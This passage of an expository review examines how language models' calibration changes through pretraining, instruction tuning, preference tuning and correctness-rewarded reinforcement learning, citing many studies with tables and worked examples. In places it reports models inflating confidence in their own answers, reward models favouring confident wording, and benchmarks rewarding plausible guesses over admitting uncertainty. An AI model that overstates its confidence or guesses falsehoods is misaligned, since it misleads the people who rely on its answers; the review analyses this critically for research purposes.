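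The underconfidence of base models that reason first follows from the way confidence is defined here. On GSM8K the most common answer among the 50 was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead. Suppose 30 responses reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes. Confidence is then 60%, and if the same thing happens on every problem, accuracy is 100%. The mathematics itself did not cause the underconfidence, since the same base models were calibrated on these problems, though less accurate, when they answered immediately. Reasoning helps a model because it leads to answers the model could not have predicted at the start, and that unpredictability breaks the condition for calibration.

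Nakkiran and colleagues also tested that condition more directly. They gave five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, a small trainable add-on and taught it to produce the model's eventual answer to a GSM8K question immediately, giving each answer as often as the model did, right or wrong. Where the add-on learned this well, the original model was well calibrated. It did badly when models reasoned first and when the smallest model answered in sentences, and calibration errors were larger in those cases. The comparison has only 15 points, from five models and three answer styles, and all come from one model family and one set of problems. Still, the method is impressive because it predicts calibration without needing any correct answers.

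### Does a better base model become more overconfident?

Among base models that answered immediately, calibration error (ECE) was not correlated with accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish how much text or computation they used. More accurate base models were also more confident, and the increase in confidence roughly matched the increase in accuracy. The overconfidence gap can't exceed ECE, so if ECE is low in both weak and strong models, the gap can't widen much.

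Calibration ties a model's average confidence to its accuracy, but it doesn't determine how confident the model is when it's wrong. A base model that was 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated. So would a better one that was 80% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time, but its confidence on wrong answers would be 80% instead of 60%. A different model could also be right 80% of the time if it were certain of 60 answers in 100, all of them correct, and 50% sure of the other 40, half of them correct. It would be just as well calibrated, but its confidence on wrong answers would be only 50%.

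Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested whether adjusting models' confidence in single tokens would improve their predictions. They recorded the predictions of 45 publicly available base models, ranging from 7 million to 72 billion parameters, on web text from August 2026, which is recent enough that it is unlikely to overlap with the training data. On half of the texts, they fitted a correction that could raise or lower the probability of each model's top-ranked token. They then checked whether the correction improved predictions on the other half.

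The correction hardly reduced the loss. The largest reduction was 0.044%, for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and one of the 45 models did slightly worse with the correction. Corrections that could change the probabilities of all the tokens reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. Small reductions don't prove that calibration is perfect, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, because a better correction might reduce the loss more. The loss is also insensitive to small gaps between confidence and accuracy. But they also measured ECE for the Pythia and Qwen models, and it was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points.

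Model size made a modest difference to calibration. The largest Qwen2.5 model has more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.76 points lower. ECE did not clearly change between the 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions.

### Earlier studies found that size helps

Earlier research on multiple-choice questions found that calibration can improve as base models get larger. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported this result, which Nakkiran and colleagues contrast with their own. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found the same and showed that longer pretraining also improves calibration.

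Zhu and colleagues used Pythia, a set of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all eight on the same text in the same order and released many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Zhu and colleagues used token probability to measure confidence on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and choosing an answer letter on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

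On ordinary text, models of every size had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. On names, larger models were more accurate and better calibrated. On the exam, models of all sizes scored only slightly better than chance, but ECE fell steadily as size increased because the larger models gave lower probabilities to the letters they chose.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their own limits, but the result may be less impressive than that. A model could reach perfect calibration here by giving each of the four letters a probability of 25% on every question. It would only need to have learned that the letters are about equally common, and its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The fall in ECE at constant accuracy still answers part of the question, because it means that more training in this case made models less confident,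 and rightly so.

They followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through training and found a similar pattern. On ordinary text, accuracy and calibration both improved very early. Accuracy then kept rising while ECE stayed low, so a model can be well calibrated long before it has finished learning. On the exam, accuracy barely changed, while calibration kept improving until the last checkpoint, when ECE rose. They mention overfitting as a possible cause, but Pythia has no later checkpoints to show whether the rise would have continued.

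These findings are compatible with the lack of a size effect in the newer experiments, because they are based on the token probability of a single letter, while the newer experiments use agreement among sampled answers to open questions. Choosing a letter is also a separate skill, and a small base model may have seen many short factual statements but few exam questions with lettered options. Its letter probabilities would then have more room to improve. The fall in ECE on multiple-choice exams therefore does not show that a larger model's confidence is better in general.

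### A small rise in calibration error

Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, reports the opposite, that calibration got worse during training. He trained GPT-2 models, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 dataset for 3,000 steps, with five random seeds. He measured confidence by how far the next-token probabilities were from giving every token an equal chance.

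| Average over the five runs | Steps 50–1,500 | Steps 1,550–2,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (distance from equal chances) | 9.471 | 9.523 |
| ECE on WikiText-2 | 0.0049 | 0.0058 |
| ECE on AG News | 0.033 | 0.040 |

Confidence and ECE both rose in all five runs. Durai calls this a paradox and advises developers not to release models from the second phase. But on WikiText-2, ECE rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point, from 0.0049 to 0.0058, and both values are very low. The paper gives the increase as 23.4%, but these figures give about 18%, and rounding alone cannot explain the difference. On AG News, a set of news articles that the models had not trained on, ECE rose more, by 0.7 percentage points.

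The result is statistically significant, so it probably isn't noise, but it doesn't show that confidence rose faster than accuracy. Durai doesn't report accuracy, and ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. WikiText-2 is also tiny for pretraining, at about two million words. If the models went through it several times, the rise may only reflect the familiar growth of confidence on repeated data, and would then be weak evidence about a single pass over trillions of tokens.

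### Long texts drift the other way

A model that is calibrated on the next token may not be calibrated over a whole page. During pretraining, it always predicts the next token of text that somebody else wrote. When it generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any odd ones, and the pretraining loss never measures its predictions in that situation.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares two averages of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gives to each token. The average over text the model writes is its entropy, which measures how uncertain it is while writing. The average over text written by people is the ordinary log loss. A model is calibrated in this sense if the two averages are equal.

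They tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on continuing Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text, plus any story prompt or programming problem, and wrote up to 1,024 more. Entropy kept rising as the text got longer, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. The models were therefore increasingly underconfident as texts got longer, and in practice their writing becomes incoherent.

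Scale helped very little with prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law, in which error is proportional to model size raised to some power.

| Model families | Exponent for prose | Exponent for code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia (older) | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (newer) | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

Cutting the error to a tenth takes a model about 700 times as large if the exponent is −0.35, but about 50 million times as large if it is −0.13, so in practice size alone will not solve the problem in the second case.

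Cao and colleagues offer a simple model of why prose should be so much harder than code. Suppose a model goes off the rails whenever it writes something that it saw only once in training. More training text turns some of those rare items into familiar ones, but it also brings in new rare items. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common item is proportional to 1/*i*^α, the chance of writing an item seen only once among *m* training examples is proportional to

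$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

The measured α was about 1 for the two prose datasets, so the exponent is nearly zero and more data hardly helps. For code, α was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. That is close to the observed value, though with only three datasets the match could be partly luck.

Users rarely see this drift because developers correct for it, commonly by lowering the sampling temperature or excluding improbable tokens. In the tests, lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text, so the model's output became more coherent but less varied. The temperature that balanced entropy and loss was similar for small and large models, another sign that increasing model size had not fixed the problem.

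Base models' mathematical reasoning and long prose both have too much variety, which is underconfidence, so neither shows confidence outpacing accuracy. The two studies use different measurements, and neither tests whether the results share a cause, such as accumulated errors.

### Does confidence follow individual facts?

A model could be well calibrated on average without its confidence responding to what it has just learned. Suppose its confidence tracks how hard questions are, so that it is high for questions about famous people and low for questions about obscure ones. This would separate right answers from wrong ones quite well. But if further training taught the model an obscure fact, its confidence on that question should rise too.

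Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this by comparing checkpoints of the same model. They used the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, and Marin, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose a good deal during training. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 answered 51.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly after about 0.6 trillion tokens and 65.6% after 5.9 trillion.

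That rise is the net result of changes in both directions. Between 40% of the way through pretraining and the end, the smaller Olmo 3 model went from wrong to right on 527 of 4,960 questions and from right to wrong on 226. Wang and colleagues collected the questions on which two checkpoints differed in this way. Both checkpoints answer the same question, so topic and difficulty can't explain the difference, and only a signal that changes with the model's knowledge can show which checkpoint is right.

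They measured confidence with a variant of sampled agreement. They searched for ten high-probability answers instead of drawing random responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and added up the probabilities in each group. On the questions where knowledge had changed, they also adjusted the two checkpoints' confidences to reflect that exactly one of the two answers was right. For instance, if both checkpoints are 80% sure, each answer gets 50%.

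The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the score from ignoring the model's confidence and assuming that later checkpoints are more likely to be right.

| Model and questions | All questions | Questions where knowledge changed | Order of checkpoints alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.733 | 0.627 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.897 | 0.823 | 0.783 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.903 | 0.808 | 0.712 |
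| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.873 | 0.741 | 0.633 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.735 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.893 | 0.754 | 0.653 |

For Marin on Jeopardy questions, AUROC was 0.886 on all questions but 0.760 where knowledge had changed, and simply trusting the later checkpoint gave 0.735. Confidence does follow knowledge, but more weakly than the AUROC on all questions suggests. Weighting facts gained and facts lost equally removes the advantage of later checkpoints. The checkpoint with the right answer was then the more confident of the two in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and question set, compared with 50% by chance.

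Wang and colleagues then showed that the overall AUROC can be misleading. They took an earlier checkpoint's confidences on TriviaQA questions and reused them, unchanged, for later checkpoints answering the same questions. These confidences couldn't reflect anything the model had learned since, yet they still reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 across all questions. On questions where the model's knowledge had changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.5. Much of a model's apparent ability to judge what it knows is therefore a stable ranking of questions by difficulty.

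Some drop is unavoidable, because these are hard cases by selection. When a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, a slight change in its weights can turn a right answer into a wrong one, while even ideal confidence would barely move. To find out how much better a confidence measure could do, Wang and colleagues used separate questions with known answers to train add-ons that predict whether the checkpoints being tested were right. For Marin on Jeopardy, these reached 0.890 on all questions and 0.825 where knowledge had changed. The drop was about half as large as with sampled agreement, which suggests that the model contains information about whether its answers are right that agreement among them doesn't capture.

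An add-on trained on early checkpoints gave mixed results on later ones, even though the information it needed was evidently present. Training it on the same checkpoints it was tested on worked better, but that advantage largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues switched from quiz questions to biomedical ones.

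## Instruction tuning and preference tuning

Most people use a base model only after developers have tuned it on example responses and then on people's preferences. This tuning usually makes the model's confidence less reliable even as it improves the answers. The best-known early evidence is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On part of the MMLU exam, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before tuning to 0.074 after. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call the report a notable exception, because later releases did not continue to publish such figures. The comparison covered all of GPT-4's tuning at once, so it could not show which step raised the error.

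### How a reward changes probabilities

In preference tuning, each response *y* gets a score *r*(*y*), the reward, usually from a reward model that developers have trained to predict which of two responses people would choose. If training only raised the average reward, the model would end up always giving the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The tuned model π should maximise

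$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The number β sets how much a departure costs. To find the best π, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Putting this into the objective turns it into

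$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is another divergence, which is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times *e* to the power *r*/β.

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer's odds go up by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, so the probabilities become 0.92 and 0.08. This change doesn't depend on which answer is right, and the extra reward could have come from a friendlier tone.

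Whether this produces overconfidence depends on how well the reward tracks correctness. For example, a base model might be 60% sure of its favourite answer on many such questions and right 60% of the time. After tuning, the model always chooses the answer with the higher reward. It is 92% sure if that answer was already its favourite and 83% sure if it wasn't, or about 88% on average. Its accuracy is the share of questions on which the right answer has the higher reward. If that share is 75%, the model is more accurate than before but overconfident by 13 points. If the share is 100%, it is underconfident by 12 points.

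Under the same formula, if the reward adds the same amount to the favourite's lead on every question, discrimination as measured by AUROC doesn't change, because the order of the confidences stays the same. If the amount varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as style, the variation adds noise to that order.

### Six models before and after tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of tuning from the effect of the chat format, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant messages. Earlier studies had always tested tuned models in the chat format and base models without it. The new study tested six open models on MMLU in three ways: the base version with a plain prompt, the tuned version with the same prompt, and the tuned version in its chat format.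 It measured confidence by token probability.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
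| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Tuning alone also worsened the Brier score by 0.065, even though higher accuracy would normally improve it.

According to the paper, these ECE figures cover the probabilities of all four options on each question, not just the chosen one, so they don't measure the overconfidence gap. Over all four options, average confidence is always 25% and one option in four is right, so the gap is zero for any model. Some of the figures are also too high for that definition. The tuned Gemma 3 4B in chat format was right 58% of the time. If it had been certain of every answer, its ECE would have been 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 over its chosen answers. The reported value is 0.42. If the figures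 do describe chosen answers, and if all the error was overconfidence, then average confidence rose by about 17 points while accuracy rose by about four. Either way, the study scored every version by the same method, and ECE got worse for all six models.

Asking the models directly gave the same result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model every option in turn, asked how likely that option was to be correct, and measured the response in three ways: the probability of the word "true", a stated percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The tuned version had a higher ECE than its base version in all 36 comparisons. The chat format raised the ECE of tuned models in 12 of 18 comparisons and lowered it in the rest.

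### More confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the chat format to vary who appeared to have given an answer. They put the same answer to the same question in either the assistant's message or the user's message, and then asked for the model's confidence.

| Method | Extra confidence when the answer appears as the model's own | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
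| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Seven-step scale | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

All six models showed the effect with all three methods. It was smaller on grade-school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also showed it, with 7.6 to 22.2 points of extra confidence.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since otherwise it would have given a different one. That reasoning would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but the experiment presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own, so at least three were answers it would not have given. The effect was strongest among wrong answers that received almost no confidence when they came from the user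 but up to 60% when they were presented as the model's own. For those answers, the format hid doubt that the model was able to report.

One prompt used the phrase "your answer" and the other used "the answer", so some of the effect may come from this difference in wording.

Because of this bias, users can reduce a model's overconfidence, though not remove it, by pasting its answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be correct. Only one of the four options on each question is correct, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they totaled between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

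### Reward models that score confidence itself

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced one source of high stated confidence to the reward model. They took pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and attached an invented confidence score out of 10 to each. When they compared two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently rated the copy with a confidence score of 7 to 10 above the copy with a score of 0 to 3, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. The reward models chose the worse response much more often when it had the high confidence score and the better response had the low one.

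By the formula above, even a small bonus for confident wording will make that wording much more common if β is small. Leng and colleagues also tested this in training. They started from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and used reinforcement learning to raise its reward, with or without requests for a confidence score among the training prompts. In a further version, they first retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when the models answered immediately:

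| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary reward model | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| Ordinary reward model, with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| Retrained reward model, with requests for confidence | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |

The last two rows differ only in the reward model, so they are the best evidence for the explanation. When the ordinary reward model could score stated confidence during training, the model's confidence stopped distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. On grade-school mathematics without written reasoning, it was right 10.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model with the same accuracy that stated complete confidence in every answer would have exactly this ECE and AUROC. Retraining the reward model nearly halved the ECE on CommonsenseQA, but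 the AUROC remained below that of the instruction-tuned model, so the retraining mostly lowered confidence overall.

The second row fits less well with the claim that preference tuning makes calibration worse. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary preference tuning raises ECE, but it lowered Llama 3's ECE in nine of 12 comparisons, mostly because stated confidence was already near its maximum while accuracy had far more room to rise. On the mathematics problems with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If all of that error was overconfidence, average stated confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. AUROC, however, was only 0.51 before tuning and 0.52 after. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose in five of six comparisons on three of the question sets, though never by more than 0.014.

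AUROC fell in six of the 12 Llama comparisons and rose in the other six. It mostly fell when the model answered immediately and mostly rose when it reasoned first. Nearly all the values were between 0.5 and 0.65, so stated confidence predicted errors poorly both before and after preference tuning.

### The collapse of alternatives

Tuning can also make a model assign too high a probability to the letter it chooses as an answer, such as "B", which is hard to explain by a reward model's bias towards confident wording. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute this overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a tuned model favours one response more strongly than people do.

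The reward formula shows how tuning can make a model favour a response more strongly than people do. Reward models are usually fitted so that when the rewards of two responses differ by 1, about 73% of people would choose the one with the higher reward, which is odds of *e* to 1. Tuning multiplies the model's starting odds by the odds among people raised to the power 1/β. If the two responses start out equally likely and β is 1, the tuned model gives the popular one 73% of the time, matching people's choices. With β at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β at 0.1, 99.995% of the time. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but it aims for the same optimum.

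Xiao and colleagues argue that this habit carries over from whole responses to exam questions, so that the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct. They measured an ECE of 0.14 to 0.20 in four preference-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They chose these models because they were poorly calibrated, and they mention that the official tuned Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated, so the figures show how bad the problem can get but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

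Their remedy was to train the models on 3,000 exam questions with known answers, using the ordinary logarithmic loss. ECE fell to between 0.02 and 0.07. In the model based on Llama 3.1, it fell from 0.195 to 0.024 while accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.1%. Temperature scaling reduced that model's ECE only to 0.113. Preference tuning had therefore not destroyed the information needed for calibration. The improvement doesn't show that preference collapse caused the overconfidence, however, because training on the right answers under a proper scoring rule should help with almost any kind of overconfidence.

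A more aggressive version of the training, which also taught the models to predict the text of the questions, raised the Llama-based model's accuracy to 83.4%. Its ECE was 0.090, even though Xiao and colleagues had added a term to the loss to limit it. With the question-text training alone, accuracy reached about 90% but calibration was poor. With the calibration term alone, the model ended up guessing at random, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero.

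### Which kind of tuning does the harm?

Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning worsened calibration and that preference tuning did not worsen it further. They tuned LLaMA-7B for three epochs on either Alpaca, a set of requests and responses that an OpenAI model generated, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. ECE generally rose with each epoch, and Alpaca harmed calibration more than an equal amount of OpenAssistant data did. They suspect the reason is that Alpaca's responses are less varied, but acknowledge that this is mostly intuition.

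Instruction tuning uses a proper scoring rule, so its harm to calibration must come from something else. The obvious candidate is repeated passes through a small dataset, which also made image classifiers overconfident. This fits well with a result on MMLU, where one epoch of training on OpenAssistant left the model better calibrated than the base model, and later epochs undid the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues then applied preference tuning to the model trained on Alpaca and saw no significant change in ECE over three more epochs. They describe preference tuning as maintaining calibration, but the model was already poorly calibrated. They also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA had kept ECE almost constant between epochs, often within about 0.001. It may also have kept ECE stable during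 preference tuning.

In later comparisons, however, preference tuning made calibration worse. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* includes results for successive versions of one Llama 3.1 8B model on medical exam questions, where ECE rose from 0.149 after instruction tuning to 0.251 after direct preference optimisation. Preference tuning also caused most of the harm to calibration in the Mistral family that Nakkiran and colleagues tested. These later results cover two model families, while Zhu and colleagues tested one. Both families were tuned with direct preference optimisation, whereas Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model. The conflict may therefore reflect differences in methods and settings more than the effect of preference tuning in general.

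### Questions on which the answer stays the same

Higher confidence in a tuned model is justified if the model is more accurate than its base model. One way to control for this is to compare the two only on questions where they give the same answer. Their accuracy on those questions is identical, so any difference in confidence can't reflect a difference in accuracy.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* matches a tuned model's confidence to its base model's only on questions where the two give the same answer. Where the answers differ, the base model's confidence refers to an answer that the tuned model didn't give, and matching on every question left the tuned model underconfident. Suppose a base model is 70% sure of each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 70 right. The tuned model changes 20 of the answers. The base model had six of those 20 right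 and the tuned model has ten, which raises the total to 74. If developers match the tuned model's confidence to the base model's 70% on all 100 questions, it will be underconfident by four points.

For the tuned Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, this lowered ECE from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than ordinary temperature scaling with a small set of labelled questions (0.097). The two models don't need to be related. Using the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

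The same example shows a weakness in the method. The base model was right on 64 of the 80 answers that didn't change, or 80%, but its confidence in them was only 70%. An answer is more likely to be right when a better model agrees with it, so a model that is well calibrated overall can be underconfident on these questions, and some extra confidence on them is justified.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared the internal states of base and tuned models. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the state after each layer into provisional probabilities for the four answer options. When the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B agreed on the answer, their provisional probabilities were nearly the same through the layers, but the tuned version ended up more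 confident. When they disagreed, their probabilities were similar in the early layers and then diverged sharply at an intermediate layer.

Tuning therefore seems to change how the model arrives at some answers and to raise its confidence in many others without changing them. Only the first effect can improve accuracy. Luo and colleagues also found that scaling each model's scores by a single temperature removed most of the calibration error, reducing ECE from 0.167 to 0.024 in Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.238 to 0.052 in Gemma 3 27B. That suggests that much of the excess confidence is a general inflation of the scores, as in overtrained image classifiers.

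### Confidence in languages that tuning left out

If tuning raises confidence in general, it should do so even on subjects about which it taught the model nothing. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with languages in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They tuned three base models on instruction data in languages with plentiful text, then measured token probability on two translated exams, GlobalMMLU in 42 languages and MMLU-ProX in 29. The table shows averages over all the languages for one of the tuning datasets, Tulu 3.

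| Model and exam | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GlobalMMLU | 32.6% | 35.9% | 0.051 | 0.185 |
| Mistral-7B, GlobalMMLU | 35.4% | 39.1% | 0.041 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GlobalMMLU | 43.1% | 44.0% | 0.023 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU-ProX | 13.7% | 22.3% | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-ProX | 23.8% | 31.2% | 0.150 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-ProX | 19.2% | 29.6% | 0.143 | 0.163 |

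The clearest case is Yoruba, a West African language that was absent from the tuning data. On the Yoruba version of GlobalMMLU, confidence rose after tuning but accuracy did not change. The increase was unjustified, and it would have given a Yoruba speaker more reason to believe answers that were no more accurate than before.

Huang and colleagues describe the accuracy gains in such languages as marginal or absent. That description fits the results on GlobalMMLU better than those on MMLU-ProX, where average accuracy rose by seven to ten points. Mistral-7B's ECE even improved on MMLU-ProX, because the model's accuracy rose enough to offset its extra confidence.

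Label smoothing prevented most of the harm without any data in the missing languages. It changes the tuning target from 100% on the correct next token to a mixture that spreads a small share, here 10%, evenly over all tokens, so complete certainty no longer gives the lowest loss. After tuning on another dataset, OpenHermes, Gemma 2 2B had an ECE on GlobalMMLU of 0.317 without label smoothing and 0.044 with it. Its accuracy was 37.2% without label smoothing and 37.0% with it.

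## Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers

Preference tuning can make a model overconfident by rewarding a confident tone. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers avoids this problem, because tone doesn't affect the reward. It can still make a model overconfident, because the model gets the most reward by always giving the answer most likely to be correct, even when that answer is doubtful.

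### Why certainty earns the most

Suppose answer A is right on 60% of questions of a certain kind and answer B on the other 40%, and the model can't tell which questions are which. If it gives A with probability π and earns one point for each right answer, its expected reward is

$$0.6\pi + 0.4(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\pi,$$

which is highest at π = 1.

Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A calibrated base model would give A 60% of the time and B 40%, so it would be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The average probability of the answers it gave would also be 52%. After training, it always gives A, so its accuracy is 60% and its samples agree 100% of the time. Accuracy has risen by 8 percentage points and confidence by 48.

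Pretraining would not produce this result, because the logarithmic loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. Under the correctness reward, the push on A's log-odds is 0.2π(1 − π), which shrinks as π approaches 1 but stays positive. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would stop the rise short of 100%, but developers often leave it out of this kind of training.

The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses are right, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets no correction on that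 question.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, stating that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response unless training also rewards variety. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. Certainty on a training question is also harmless if the answer is right. Their more important argument is that a model that is nearly certain on its training questions will also be nearly certain on similar new ones, including those with different answers. Image classifiers become overconfident in much the same way.

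### Doubt that earns nothing

When training rewards only correctness, the model usually doesn't have to state its confidence, and it would get no extra reward for stating it accurately. A right answer gets one point whether the model says it is 55% or 100% sure. The reward therefore doesn't push stated confidence up or down, and any change in it is a side effect of other changes to the weights.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common benchmarks also encourage models to produce plausible falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who use such scores to choose between models will favour the ones that guess.

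Their alternative is to subtract points for wrong answers. As Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, set it out, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold. With a chance *p* of being right, answering beats abstaining if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > t.$$

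At a threshold of 75%, a model loses three points for a wrong answer. This argument explains why models guess, but not why they state high confidence in their guesses. A model that answered every question would get the same benchmark score if it added "I'm only 5% sure" where appropriate.

### One training run, two opposite results

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment on this stage in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two different paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the needed paragraphs in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. A second run used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Neither run penalised the model for moving away from its starting point.

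On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other question sets, the same model's accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

If all the calibration error is overconfidence, average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. By that calculation, confidence rose from about 93% to 100% on HotpotQA, with nearly the same rise on the other sets, so the difference between datasets came from accuracy. Accuracy rose faster than confidence on HotpotQA but more slowly on the other sets.

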